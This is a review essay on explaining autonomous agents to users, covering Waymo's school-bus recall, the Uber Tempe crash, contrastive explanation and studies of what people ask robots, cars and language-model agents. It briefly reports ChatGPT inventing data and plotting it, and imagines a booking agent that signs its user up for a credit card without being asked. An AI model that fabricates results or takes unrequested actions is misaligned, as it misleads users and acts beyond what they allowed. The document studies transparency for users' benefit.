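# Explaining autonomous agents to their users: the questions people ask and whether one framework can answer them

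## Agents, architectures and the forms a question can take

An autonomous agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Examples include driverless taxis, care robots and software assistants that write code or book travel. People who use these agents, or share a road with them, want to know what the agent did, why, how it knew what it knew and what it would do if something went wrong. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field that tries to answer such questions. Most XAI research has dealt with single outputs of a trained model, such as a refused loan, and Sado, Loo and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, found little research on agents that pursue goals over time.

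Agents are harder to explain than loan decisions partly because the reason for an action is often spread over several parts of the system. In the autumn of 2025, some driverless taxis run by Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, slowed or stopped for school buses and then drove past them while the buses still had their red lights flashing or their stop arms out. Anyone watching would have asked why the car didn't stay stopped. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, gives the company's explanation. The software had long included a feature that keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting at a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle,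 and it moved off to clear the way. The car had detected the bus and yielded to it, but the new prediction method caused the older feature to override the requirement to wait.

Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, but on 12 January 2026 another of its cars passed a school bus in Austin, Texas. This time, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US transport accident investigators, the empty car stopped and sent a query to a remote assistance worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker replied "No", and the car drove on. The investigators have not yet determined the cause. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), the regulator is now examining whether the software fix was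 adequate, and most of the incidents in its inquiry happened after Waymo had finished installing it.

In *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems*, Winikoff uses an invented crash to argue for a design with several explainers. An investigator asks a car that has hit a pedestrian, "why didn't you stop?" The car replies that another car was close behind and no other manoeuvre was possible. The investigator learns only after follow-up questions that the image-processing module had failed to classify the pedestrian as human, because the packages they were carrying hid the person from view. The first reply is true but omits the fault an investigator most needs to find.

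### What the agents are like inside

An agent's architecture is its internal structure. Five kinds matter here, and they differ in how fully they record the reasons for an agent's decisions. Engineers often call such a record a black box, after the flight recorder, but "decision log" is clearer because "black box" also means a system that nobody can see into.

A BDI (belief, desire and intention) agent keeps explicit entries for what it takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve and which plans it has adopted, and it chooses its next action by reasoning over them. Such an agent typically keeps a log of its past mental states and actions, as Sado and colleagues describe. When a user asks for an explanation, an algorithm selects which logged beliefs and goals to include, since not every entry helps the listener. The resulting explanation takes a familiar form, such as "the robot opened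 the window because it believed someone was outside".

A planner starts from a model of the world that lists the available actions and what each one requires and changes. It searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal. Afterwards, the plan and the model are available, along with a trace of the rejected options if its engineers chose to save one. Many answers follow from the plan itself, because one step makes another possible. For example, the robot fetched the key because the door was locked.

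A policy is the rule that determines which action an agent takes in each state. In a trained policy, the rule is usually a neural network that learned by trial and error which actions bring reward. Many such agents choose one action at a time and have no explicit model of the world. Engineers can log the state, the action and perhaps the scores that the network gave to the other actions, but these records contain no goal or reason, so any explanation based on what the agent wanted has to come from outside the agent.

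Modular robots, including most driverless cars, combine several of these methods. A neural network may recognise objects while written rules choose the lane. Each module can keep its own log in its own format, and the reason for an action may lie in what one module passed to the next. The NTSB worked through such a log after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact and the software classed her as a vehicle, then kept switching the label between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each change erased the record of her movements, so the software predicted that she would stay still or, once a label had held for a moment, travel along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system then delayed braking for one second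 as a precaution against false alarms. During that second the design relied on the human operator, who had been looking down.

In a language-model agent, a large language model plans the steps and calls tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to carry them out. Its record is a transcript of the instructions, any text the model wrote while working out what to do, and each tool call and its result. Of all these records, the transcript looks the most like an explanation. But the "reasoning" in it is itself an output of a neural network, and a line such as "I will check the invoice first because the totals disagree" may or may not describe what produced the choice.

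### Making information available and answering a question

Uber gave the investigators a comprehensive set of data from the car. Making information available in this way is called transparency. But a bereaved relative who asks why the car did not brake needs an explanation, which is an answer to that question. The part of a system that produces such answers is its explainer.

Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, reviewed 58 papers on the field's open problems and found no agreement on what "explainability" or "interpretability" means, with one idea often going by several names. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, present a draft standard from the engineers' institute IEEE that defines transparency rather broadly. A system is transparent if it or its designers give someone with a stake in it honest information about the causes of its behaviour, in a form that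 person can understand. Manuals and records of design decisions both count. Explainability is the part of transparency that is accessible to non-experts. The finished standard came out in March 2022, as Winfield, Watson and colleagues (2022) record in *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. Under both definitions, a system can disclose a great deal without answering anyone's questions.

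Psychologists and philosophers studied what counts as a good answer long before anyone applied the question to machines. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other and drew out three findings that XAI researchers now often cite. Human explanations are contrastive, because people ask why one thing happened instead of another. They are selective, because nobody expects the complete cause. People explaining why a barn burned down mention the dropped cigarette but not the oxygen, which is also present in barns that do not burn. Explanations are also social, because the explainer fits the answer to what the listener seems to know already. Miller adds that people find probabilities less satisfying than causes.

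Most of this evidence comes from people explaining things to people. Miller applies it to machines partly on the basis of an argument by the psychologists de Graaf and Malle that people give artificial agents human-like traits and so will expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. This is a reasonable starting assumption about listeners, but it does not establish whether an agent contains the things such an explanation would mention.

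### Six forms of question

Winikoff lists the forms of question that an explainable system should be able to answer. The last three in the table come from earlier work by Haynes and colleagues, who call them ontological, mechanistic and operational questions.

| Form | Example, put to a care robot | What the answer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Why | Why did you go into the kitchen? | The causes that matter to this listener |
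| Contrastive | Why did you bring water instead of tea? | The difference that led to water and not tea |
| Counterfactual | What would you do if I fell down? | The outcome in the changed situation |
| What is this? | What is the red light on your arm? | What the thing is |
| How does it work? | How do you find your way in the dark? | The mechanism |
| How do I use it? | How do I make you stop? | Instructions |

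In a contrastive question, the event that happened is the fact and the alternative is the foil. Speakers often state only part of the contrast. "Why didn't you stop?" names only the foil, and a plain "why did you do that?" usually implies a foil without naming it. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) gives the example of a program that labels a picture as a crow. If a user asks why, the program could point to the beak, feathers and wings. If the user asks why it chose crow instead of magpie, it should leave these out, since a magpie has them too, and point to the magpie's white colouring. The philosopher Peter Lipton's rule is that an explanation should cite a cause of the fact together with the absence of a corresponding event in the history of the missing foil. In a large system the two cases share nearly everything, and an explainer that follows this rule can leave all of that out.

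The Tempe crash shows how changing the foil changes the answer. Why did the car hold its speed four seconds before impact instead of easing off? The software had classified the woman as a vehicle, either stationary or in the next lane. Why did it not brake hard at 1.2 seconds? The software suppressed braking for one second, and even after that, the design ruled out full braking just to soften a collision the car could no longer avoid.

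Miller also separates questions with an imagined foil from questions that compare two real events. "Why did you pull away instead of waiting?" is the first kind, and for the Waymo cars of autumn 2025 the answer is that they calculated they were in the way. "Why did you pull away today, when you waited in July?" is the second kind, and the answer is the August software release. An explainer that keeps no record of software versions could answer only the first question.

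Not everyone accepts that explanation is always contrastive. The philosopher Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" is just an ordinary why-question about the combined fact "P and not Q". Lipton replied that the explainer would then have to explain both P and not Q in full, which is not what the person asking wants. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) reports a further objection from David-Hillel Ruben, that older theories of explanation can handle contrast without a special theory. The dispute matters little to someone building an explainer, who can use the foil, Q, to decide what to leave out whichever side is right.

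Contrastive and counterfactual questions are easy to confuse because both mention something that did not happen. In Winikoff's account, someone asking a contrastive question supplies the outcome, and perhaps the alternative outcome, and wants the difference that explains it, while someone asking a counterfactual question supplies a difference and wants the outcome. "Why did you drive on instead of braking?" is contrastive, and "What would you have done if you had classed her as a pedestrian from the start?" is counterfactual. The log from Tempe largely answers the first question but cannot settle the second, because it records no run in which the car classed her as a pedestrian from the start. The NTSB's account of the design suggests that steady classification as a pedestrian might have led the software to predict a path across the road, but someone would have to rerun the software with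 the altered input to find out what the car would then have done.

The machine learning term "counterfactual explanation" adds further confusion. It means a small change to the input that would have changed the output, such as a higher salary that would have got you the loan. People offer these as answers to why-questions. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) points out that contrastive and counterfactual explanations blur when there are only two possible outcomes. If the bank can only accept or refuse, any change that undoes the refusal produces the acceptance the applicant had in mind. An agent on a road has many options, so a change that stops it driving straight on might make it swerve, which tells very little to a person who asked about braking.

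### Faithful, plausible and model-agnostic

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the agent produced its behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the person who hears it. Suppose someone asks about the January incident in Austin and the explainer replies that the car thought it was blocking the bus. Anyone who had read the recall report would believe this, but it leaves out the exchange with the remote worker, the only event in the public record that came directly before the car moved. Listeners cannot catch this kind of error by judging how convincing the answer is.

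Post-hoc explanations make the gap more likely. A separate procedure constructs them after the decision, and Sado and colleagues note that they need not follow the reasoning that led to it. They are also hard to check, because Saeed and Omlin report that there is usually no known correct explanation to compare them with.

A model-agnostic method needs no access to the agent's internals. It uses only the agent's inputs and outputs, so the same method can serve a BDI agent and a neural network. In the Waymo case, such a method could detect the rise in the rate at which cars passed school buses and, by counting incidents, tie it to a software release. It could not find the mistaken calculation about blocking the bus, which was inside the software. Waymo's engineers identified the fault while analyzing the rise in passes.

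### The disputed question

Researchers disagree about whether one framework can answer all these forms of question for agents with such different architectures. Some would explain every agent by its beliefs, goals and preferences, since people already explain each other's behaviour that way. Others would rely on observed behaviour alone, mapping what the agent does in which situations. Winikoff would give each component an explainer suited to it and put them all behind one interface. A language model could also turn any agent's records into answers in ordinary language. Winfield and colleagues describe a standard that specifies only what people must be able to find out and leaves the mechanism to the builders.

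## What people ask robots, vehicles and software agents

Whether one framework can serve every agent depends partly on what users would ask it. Since at least 2007, researchers have compiled question catalogues for agents, which are sorted lists of the questions people ask, or might ask, a system. Some catalogues record what people asked after using a system or watching one at work. Others record what researchers or designers expected people to ask, and these tend to miss things that users bring up immediately.

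### Who supplied the questions

McGuinness, Glass and colleagues (2007), in *A Categorization of Explanation Questions for Task Processing Systems*, noted that little work had listed the questions an explainer must handle, and proposed a set of question types for software that carries out tasks. Their companion paper, *Explaining Task Processing in Cognitive Assistants That Learn*, applies these types to CALO, an office assistant that uses a BDI system to manage its tasks. In the main example, CALO buys a laptop by collecting three quotes, obtaining a signed approval form and sending the order to the purchasing department. The user can interrupt to ask why it is doing a step, why it has not finished, when it will finish or what sources it used. Other question types cover plans, past steps, the order of tasks and who requested them.

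The researchers wrote the first version of this list themselves and refined it after ten people at the research institute SRI International had used CALO for about two weeks. Many said they could not tell whether to trust a result because they did not know what information it was based on. The participants knew beforehand that the interviews would be about trust and understanding, which may have encouraged such remarks. *Toward Establishing Trust in Adaptive Agents* (Glass, McGuinness and Wolverton, 2008) identified eight themes in what CALO's test users said about trust and concluded that explanations could address most of their concerns.

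Lim and Dey (2009) studied what users want to know about context-aware applications, which sense something about a person's situation and adjust to it. They wrote scenarios based on four real applications. In a first experiment, they collected the kinds of information people wanted. In a second, they asked people which kinds they would want to know and whether receiving them would be satisfying. The resulting list covers inputs, outputs, why, why not, how, what if, what else, how certain the system is and how to control it.

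Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer (2011), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Agent Behavior*, drew on the literature on explanation and their own experience of building agents for virtual training. They introduced the idea of an explanation context, meaning the level of description an answer uses, such as physical, psychological, social or organisational. Someone asked why they left a note on a colleague's desk could answer that they wanted the colleague to find it, or that they wanted to remind the colleague of something. Both answers give a goal, but only the second would interest most people. They had this problem with a virtual job candidate for negotiation training. Their first version explained the candidate's acceptance of an offer by its goal of getting through the bidding phase, which was true but did not help a trainee understand what the candidate wanted.

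In *Questioning the AI*, Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020) started the XAI Question Bank, one of the most cited catalogues, by listing existing explanation methods for machine learning models and the questions each could answer. They sorted these questions into nine categories. Three cover the system's training data, output and performance. The other six are how, why, why not, what if, "how to be that" (what change would produce a different prediction) and "how to still be this" (what could change without altering the prediction). The researchers then interviewed 20 designers and user-experience specialists at IBM and drew 170 user questions from the conversations, so the bank's only evidence of what users ask is what these practitioners remembered. The nine categories covered 124 of the 170 questions. The researchers set aside another 22 as too specific to one product and sorted the remaining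 24 into five new forms of question.

In *How to Support Users in Understanding Intelligent Systems?*, Eiband and colleagues (2022) identified the user questions implied by earlier papers on human-computer interaction. They sorted these papers by what users seek to know, how they gain that knowledge and what kind of knowledge they end up with. In the 2020 version of the paper, examples of what users seek to know include why the system did something, what its makers developed it for and how trustworthy it is. Researchers can use the scheme to notice their assumptions about users, but not to learn how often users ask these questions.

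Sipos, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) tried the Question Bank on actual users in *Identifying Explanation Needs of End-users* and found gaps. Twelve art historians spent about 25 minutes each searching museum collections with an image-retrieval tool for their own research, thinking aloud as they worked. The researchers didn't ask them to come up with questions, but matched their remarks to the bank's 49 questions and had to add 11 more, along with a new category for the user interface. Several of the additions are very ordinary, such as who is responsible for the system, whether it learns from what the user does, and how updates have affected it. A Waymo passenger would have needed to ask that last question after the software release of August 2025. The coders also found some of the bank's existing questions hard to tell apart, and often matched the same remark to both "How does the system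 make predictions?" and "What is the system's overall logic?"

### What people would ask a household robot

The largest of these collections for robots is in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* by Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), who recruited 100 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Half were women, the average age was 32, and almost three-quarters lived in the UK, the US or South Africa. Thirty-three had interacted with a robot before and four had programmed one.

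The researchers prepared 15 short videos and seven written reports. The videos came from public demonstrations and showed robots folding laundry, loading a dishwasher, feeding a cat or making a stir-fry. Each report described what a robot had done while its owner was away, such as cleaning the dishes, tidying the living room and returning to the charger. Each participant watched four or five videos, read two reports and wrote down questions for the robot. The researchers collected 2,037 entries and removed 144, most of them commands phrased as questions, such as "Could you clean the fridge?" That left 1,893 questions, about 19 per person. The first author sorted them into 12 categories and 70 subcategories, which were derived from the questions rather than from an existing scheme.

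| Category | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Execution details | 21.4% | What temperature did you cook the food at? |
| Abilities | 12.6% | Can you wash the dishes for me too? |
| Assessment of itself or the task | 10.7% | Is it cooked enough to be safe to eat? |
| Why | 9.8% | Why did you put the eggs in the fridge? |
| State of the environment | 8.1% | What items do we have to make a meal? |
| Time | 6.5% | How long did it take you to tidy the room? |
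| How did you know | 6.4% | How do you know the difference between clean and dirty dishes? |
| Mental state | 6.2% | Did you enjoy the task? |
| Potential issues | 6.1% | What happens if you drop a piece of clothing? |
| How did you decide | 5.4% | How did you pick the lunchbox items? |
| Future actions | 4.3% | Does the rug need to be vacuumed? |
| Technical details | 2.7% | How do you see the objects around you? |

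In the most common category, people ask for plain facts about what happened. "What temperature did you cook the food at?" doesn't obviously fit any of Winikoff's six forms of question, and a robot can answer it only if it recorded the temperature. To answer a question about the environment, such as whether any food has expired, a robot might even have to go and look.

Why-questions, the main subject of XAI research, make up fewer than one in ten of the questions collected. Of these why-questions, 28% name an alternative, or foil, as in "Why did you throw away the milk immediately instead of asking me first?" Explicitly contrastive questions are therefore under 3% of the collection, fewer than what-if questions (77, or about 4%). Most why-questions leave the foil unstated, so the explainer will usually have to infer it. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that a robot asked why it chose the orange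 could look at which other fruits were on the table.

Three of the categories are similar. People who ask "How did you know" want to know whether the robot's knowledge came from its sensors, its training or something a person told it. "How did you decide" is closer to "why", but people who ask it often want to know the procedure. A robot that has watered the plants could answer that it measured the soil moisture and compared it with a target, without giving any further reason.

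Even when an agent can easily answer a question about its mental states, the answer may be inappropriate. About a third of these questions are about emotions, such as whether the robot found the work boring. Wachowiak and colleagues cite a UK AI Security Institute survey in which 61% of participants thought it wrong for a chatbot to express emotions and 19% thought it acceptable.

### Which answers people thought important

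Participants also rated how important it was that a robot could answer each of their questions, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). A simple average per category would mislead, because one person may give everything a 5 and because some scenes make every question seem pressing. The researchers therefore fitted a linear mixed-effects model, which splits each rating into four parts:

rating = average for the category + offset for the participant + offset for the stimulus + remaining error

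The participant offsets had a standard deviation of 0.58 points and the stimulus offsets 0.26, so ratings depended more on the participant than on the scene. The model estimates a mean for each category after adjusting for both.

Questions about potential issues scored highest, at 4.01 on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 3.82 to 4.20). This category covers what the robot would do if something went wrong and how it makes sure that it acts correctly. "How did you know" questions scored almost as high. Why-questions scored second lowest, at 3.58 (3.42 to 3.75), above only questions about mental states, at 3.53. The 0.43-point difference between potential issues and why-questions is statistically significant (p = 0.0007 after correction for multiple comparisons), but it is smaller than the typical difference between two participants. Eight of the 66 pairs of categories differed significantly.

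These ratings are also limited because people rated only the questions they had written themselves. Those who asked what would happen if the robot dropped a plate may have been the ones who worry about dropped plates, and people who didn't think of such a question never rated one. The model corrects for participants who rate everything high, but not for this selection effect. The result supports the view that people who ask about failure care about the answer. It is weaker evidence that users in general would rate what-if questions above why-questions if shown both.

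People who liked robots more tended to rate their questions as more important. But attitudes and experience together explained only 14.1% of the variation in participants' average ratings, and experience alone did not correlate significantly with those ratings.

Experience made more difference to what people asked. The researchers compared the 76 participants who rated their experience with robots 1 to 3 on a seven-point scale with the 24 who rated it 4 to 7. Among the novices, 23.3% of questions were about execution details, against 15.7% in the experienced group, and 9.8% were about the state of the environment, against 3.1%. A larger share of the experienced group's questions were about potential issues (by 4.6 percentage points), how the robot decides (3.5) and its mental state (3.1). These differences are only suggestive, because the smaller group had just 24 people and the shares were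 not tested for significance. They also do not show what experts would ask, because most people in the experienced group had never programmed a robot.

The format of the scene had a larger effect. Execution details accounted for 36% of the questions about written reports but only 16% of those about videos, presumably because viewers could see the details for themselves. Videos led to more questions about abilities and mental states. The overall figure of 21.4% for execution details therefore depends on the mix of videos and reports. If half the questions had come from reports, it would have been about 26%. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest that the videos resemble working alongside a robot and the reports resemble coming home to one that has finished. A builder might therefore do better to use the figure for the relevant situation than the overall one.

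### How prompts, clips and coding shaped the shares

The wording of the prompts probably also affected what people asked. One prompt asked for two questions about the robot's behaviour in the task just shown that would require the robot to explain itself, which encourages questions about execution details and reasons. The other asked for two more questions, going beyond the video, that a robot like this should be able to answer, which encourages questions about other skills and things that might go wrong. Because both prompts required the same number of questions and the published shares combine the answers, the researchers partly fixed the balance between the two kinds in advance. Requiring a set number also produces questions from people who had nothing they wanted to know.

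Both prompts are about what a robot should be able to answer, which differs slightly from what the participant wants to know. A participant may write "Did you power off the washing machine?" as a sensible test for robots in general. The interviewers in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021) instead asked doctors and research nurses what an AI would need to answer to be "useful, effective and trustworthy", then why they would ask each question and what a good answer would look like. The word "trustworthy" steers people towards questions about evidence and reliability. The art historians in the study by Sipos and colleagues were not prompted for questions, and much of what they wanted to know was how to use the tool.

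The coding of the household questions is reasonably reliable. A second person re-sorted 96 of them, eight from each category, and agreed with the first author on 79%. Two people sorting at random into 12 equally common categories would agree about one time in twelve. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore roughly (0.79 − 0.08) / (1 − 0.08), or 0.77, with a confidence interval from 0.68 to 0.86. This is conventionally considered substantial agreement. It shows that another person can apply the scheme, though they might not have devised the same categories themselves.

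Some of the disagreements come from ambiguous questions. "Are you able to tell me if we're low on forks" could be about the robot's abilities or about the supply of forks. An explainer also has to choose between these readings, and a robot that only answers "yes" has probably misread the question. The researchers propose asking future participants to also write down an answer they would find satisfying.

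The clips are a more serious limit. They averaged 35 seconds and came from demonstrations, which are made to show robots succeeding. A few of the written reports mentioned failures, such as a broken plate, but the researchers say that videos of errors and breaches of social norms have still to be added. Why-questions might well have scored higher after a robot had made a mistake such as throwing away somebody's post. The researchers also sometimes changed the playback speed, which could have affected the questions about time. People were remotely controlling some of the robots in the source videos, and the editing may have cropped these operators out. The participants were therefore reacting to what the robots appeared to be doing, whether or not the robots were acting autonomously.

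Each participant also saw a given robot do a given task only once, and people are likely to ask what a machine can do when they first meet it. After a month, an owner knows that and may ask only when the robot departs from its routine. The categories are still sound, since people do ask all 12 kinds of question, and the group has since used the collection to benchmark an answering system. But the percentages describe first impressions of mostly successful robots, so they are a poor guide to how much engineering effort each category deserves.

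### Passengers and near-crashes

The two studies in *What Do People Want to Know About Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* (Molaei, Robert and Banovic, 2025) focused mainly on failure. In the first, 17 people with driving licences were told they were passengers in a fully autonomous vehicle. Each watched six 30-second videos of the view through a windscreen: two of uneventful driving, two of near-crashes and two of crashes. After each video, they could type questions to the car. A hidden researcher played the part of the car (a Wizard-of-Oz design), writing replies from expert notes on the scene and answering "I don't know" when the notes held no answer. The participants asked over 300 questions, which the researchers grouped into five types.

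| Type | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing trust | 23.9% | Was anyone hurt? |
| What the car can do and how it works | 23.3% | Can you normally see what the road signs say? |
| Testing a hypothesis or diagnosing an event | 18.5% | Did the rain affect your braking ability? |
| Contesting a decision | 18.5% | Why did you advance when there was a car in front of us? |
| Situation and state of the car | 15.5% | Are your sensors working? |

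Because the car replied, this study could record follow-up questions, which a questionnaire cannot. Participants asked an average of three to four for each main question. One participant asked why the car had moved into the centre lane, and the car replied that it was avoiding a vehicle behind. The participant then asked whether that vehicle was too close, whether it had hit the car, why the car expected a collision, whether the right lane would have been possible and whether the car had been going too slowly. The conversation moved between reasons, facts and an alternative. Part of this was due to the set-up, since the only camera faced forwards and a real passenger would have felt a collision.

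The footage came from a research archive of ordinary driving, with people at the wheel. In one crash in the archive, the driver was rummaging in the glove compartment. The questions are genuine reactions to what people believed was an autonomous vehicle, but human drivers made the mistakes they asked about. A passenger might ask different questions if the car kept switching between classifying an object as a bicycle and as something else.

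The second study, with 83 new participants in 2023, tested whether answers help. Everyone watched videos of three crashes and three near-crashes. One group saw only the videos, another also read a written account of each event, a third could ask questions of a language model that answered as the car, and a fourth had both the account and the model. The participants then took a quiz on what had happened in each scene, and then one on how autonomous vehicles work.

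The written account improved scores on the scenes. The median was 65.07 both for the group that only read the account and for the group that could also ask questions, compared with 58.33 for the group that could only ask questions and 56.74 for the group that only watched the video. Asking questions produced no statistically detectable gain, whether added to the video alone or to the account. Part of the account's advantage is built in, because the researchers drew both the account and the correct quiz answers from the experts' descriptions of the same scenes. On the second quiz, the group with both forms of help had a median of 68, against 64 for the other groups, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.085 against the group that only watched). The researchers had planned for only enough participants to detect large effects, so they could have missed a modest benefit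 from asking questions.

The conversation records help explain why questions alone did so little. Only 42% of the questions from the group without an account were about the scene they had just watched, compared with 29% from the group with one, and people cannot ask about something they don't know they missed. The model, a version of GPT-3 several generations behind current models, had the experts' notes on each scene and answered questions about the scenes with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy on broader questions about autonomous vehicles, which the notes did not cover, was 60.6% in one group and 48.2% in the other.

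Even the accurate answers could be odd. In one sample exchange, the car explains that it came too close to the vehicle in front because its attention was on "communication". This agrees with the notes, but it sounds like a distracted driver and makes no sense as an account of how an autonomous vehicle fails. Such scenes may have misled people. Molaei and colleagues report that all the participants wrongly answered that autonomous vehicles cannot recognise another vehicle stopped in front of them.

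### What recurs and what depends on the setting

The percentages in the different catalogues cannot be compared directly because the researchers sorted questions by different criteria. Wachowiak and colleagues sorted them mainly by the information requested, while Molaei and colleagues often sorted them by purpose. "Was there any damage to the vehicle?" counts as repairing trust in the passenger study, but in the household scheme it would probably fall under the state of the environment or the assessment of the task. One group also counted "Can you slow down?" as contesting a decision, while the other excluded such commands.

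Several kinds of question come up with almost every agent. People ask why the agent did something, what it did, what the current situation is, what it can do, and how it works or reaches its decisions. They also ask what its information is based on, though the wording varies with the agent. CALO's users wanted to know which sources it had used, the Question Bank includes questions about training data, owners of household robots would ask how the robot knows that a dish is clean, and passengers ask whether the car saw the other driver. A builder of almost any agent could expect these questions without running a new study.

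Other questions depend on the setting. People ask about injuries, blame and the other driver's number plate after a crash, and about expiry dates and the cat at home. People who work with a prediction tool ask about sample size or the meaning of a technical term, while questions about who authorised a task suit an office. The occasion affects what people ask as much as the type of machine does. Wachowiak and colleagues cite an earlier collection of 179 questions that visitors put to a robot at a university open day. Most were greetings, questions about the university or general facts, or questions about the robot's personality and abilities.

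The evidence is least clear for what-if questions. Lim and Dey's list and the Question Bank both include them, and people who asked a household robot about possible trouble rated those questions highest. Yet Molaei and colleagues found that passengers seldom asked them outright. This is most likely because something had already gone wrong in most of the passengers' scenes, whereas a person watching a robot carry plates can still wonder what would happen if it dropped one. The passengers' questions about the future were practical, such as whether the car was fit to drive on.

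Throughout, the passengers spoke to the car as a single thing. They did not know which part detected objects, which part planned and which part braked, and Molaei and colleagues point out that many of their questions needed information from several parts at once. For example, answering "Why did you think the car was going to hit you?" requires information about detection, prediction and the choice of manoeuvre.

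## What users of language-model agents want to know

Someone who asks a software agent to book a trip or update a spreadsheet often sees only the result and a long transcript, whereas a car passenger or the owner of a household robot can see at least part of what the machine does. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues list five things that a software agent must convey to its user, numbered A1 to A5. They drew the list from earlier research and their experience of building agents, so it reflects what designers expect users to need. The table matches each item to the closest of the 12 categories that Wachowiak and colleagues used to sort people's questions for household robots.

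| Item | What the user needs to know | When | Closest robot category |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | What can the agent do? | Before a run | Abilities (12.6%) |
| A2 | What is it about to do? | Before an action | Future actions (4.3%) |
| A3 | What is it doing now? | During a run | Execution details (21.4%), in part |
| A4 | Did it have side effects or change anything else? | Mostly afterwards | State of the environment (8.1%), in part |
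| A5 | Did it achieve the goal? | After a run | Assessment of itself or the task (10.7%) |

The two lists agree most closely on abilities and on whether the task succeeded. But abilities are harder to state for a language-model agent, because they can depend on which tool it uses. Bansal and colleagues describe asking ChatGPT to plot features from a public dataset about leaves. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool that ran its code had no internet access, so ChatGPT made up data and plotted that. Knowing that ChatGPT could browse would not have helped a user predict this.

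Side effects have no category of their own among the questions people ask about robots, perhaps because a robot's side effects, such as a broken plate, are often easy to see. A language-model agent that books a flight might also sign its user up for a credit card to get a better deal, and the itinerary wouldn't show it.

None of the items A1 to A5 is specifically about reasons, although questions about why the robot did something, how it knew and how it decided make up over a fifth of the household collection. Bansal and colleagues mention reasons mainly as a way to meet the other needs. For example, an agent could explain its plan so the user can correct it, or cite its sources so the user can check the result. They also warn against telling users everything. In one of their examples, an agent that manages social media accounts sends dozens of updates a day, and its user overlooks the one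 about a post that now coincides with a sensitive event.

### What the logs record

No field study seems to have counted how often ordinary users ask a language-model agent each kind of question about its own behaviour. The closest large log is *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which contains almost 18,000 sessions from software developers who agreed to publish their exchanges with coding agents. A language model sorted the 229,000 prompts by purpose. The most common specific purpose, at 18.2%, was to understand existing code or behaviour.

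That figure combines questions about how a program works with any questions about why the agent changed it. The sorting model was also given each prompt without the surrounding conversation, so it would probably have put a bare "why?" under "other", which holds 31.5% of the prompts. The developers were early adopters of a new logging tool, and about 16% of the sessions came from the toolmaker's own code repository.

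*Ask, Don't Equip* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) sorts by type 56 questions that a person asked while steering agents that speed up code for graphics processors. Thirteen were checks on a measurement, such as whether a gain was just noise. Ten compared a limit the agent claimed to have reached with an independent estimate, and only six were about the agent's process. This was the researchers' own case study, and they asked questions mainly to push the agent towards better ideas. The counts therefore show how experts supervise an agent on a difficult technical task, and a person using an agent to book a holiday may want to know very different things.

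### What builders mean by transparency

For *So There's a Catch-22 Here*, Naik, Passi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people at a large technology company who had built multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents pass work to one another. All 13 also used such systems in their daily work. Eight had technical jobs, such as software developer, and five had roles such as product manager or designer.

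Participants meant different things by transparency. One wanted tools to make their limits clear to users. Another wanted to see what each agent knew when it made a decision, because errors could enter there. Others wanted diagrams of the messages between agents, a tool that checks the output for bias, or open code that would let outsiders reproduce the results. One said that when something goes wrong, developers look for what information the agents fetched and why, how and why they picked a tool, and how they interacted. These are close to the "how did you know" and "how did you decide" questions that people had for robots.

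The "catch-22" in the title is how one participant described a conflict over timing. Businesses need transparency to trust these systems in the long run, but prospective adopters first want proof that the systems work. An organisation may therefore not require transparency until it already relies on the agents. Another participant said that developers usually start thinking about transparency when something unexpected happens. This is a practical problem because no one can use a decision log to explain what happened if the system didn't keep one.

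Naik and colleagues also report that developers want detailed traces for finding bugs, but the same detail can overwhelm other users. Everyone they interviewed had built such a system, so the interviewees' views on what non-technical users need are second-hand.

*Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) provides some direct evidence about users of chat systems. It reports a survey of 109 people about system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer or company gives a model and that take precedence over the user's requests. Most companies keep these instructions secret, and the participants overwhelmingly wanted more transparency about them. But the survey raised the subject, so it does not show that people would have thought to ask about them on their own.

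### Choices the user does not know about

*Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) describes a teacher who asks an agent what aquarium tickets cost for 50 children aged seven to nine and six adults. The teacher reviews the agent's steps, confirms that the price matches the website and tells the agent to buy the tickets. The price was correct for the request as worded, but the agent had assumed that all the children lived in the state, so the teacher has to pay a surcharge at the aquarium.

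The teacher did not ask about the agent's assumption because nothing looked odd. Asking "why did you use the residents' price instead of the visitors' price?" would have required the teacher to know that there were two prices. In a case like this, the explainer has to mention the choice without being asked.

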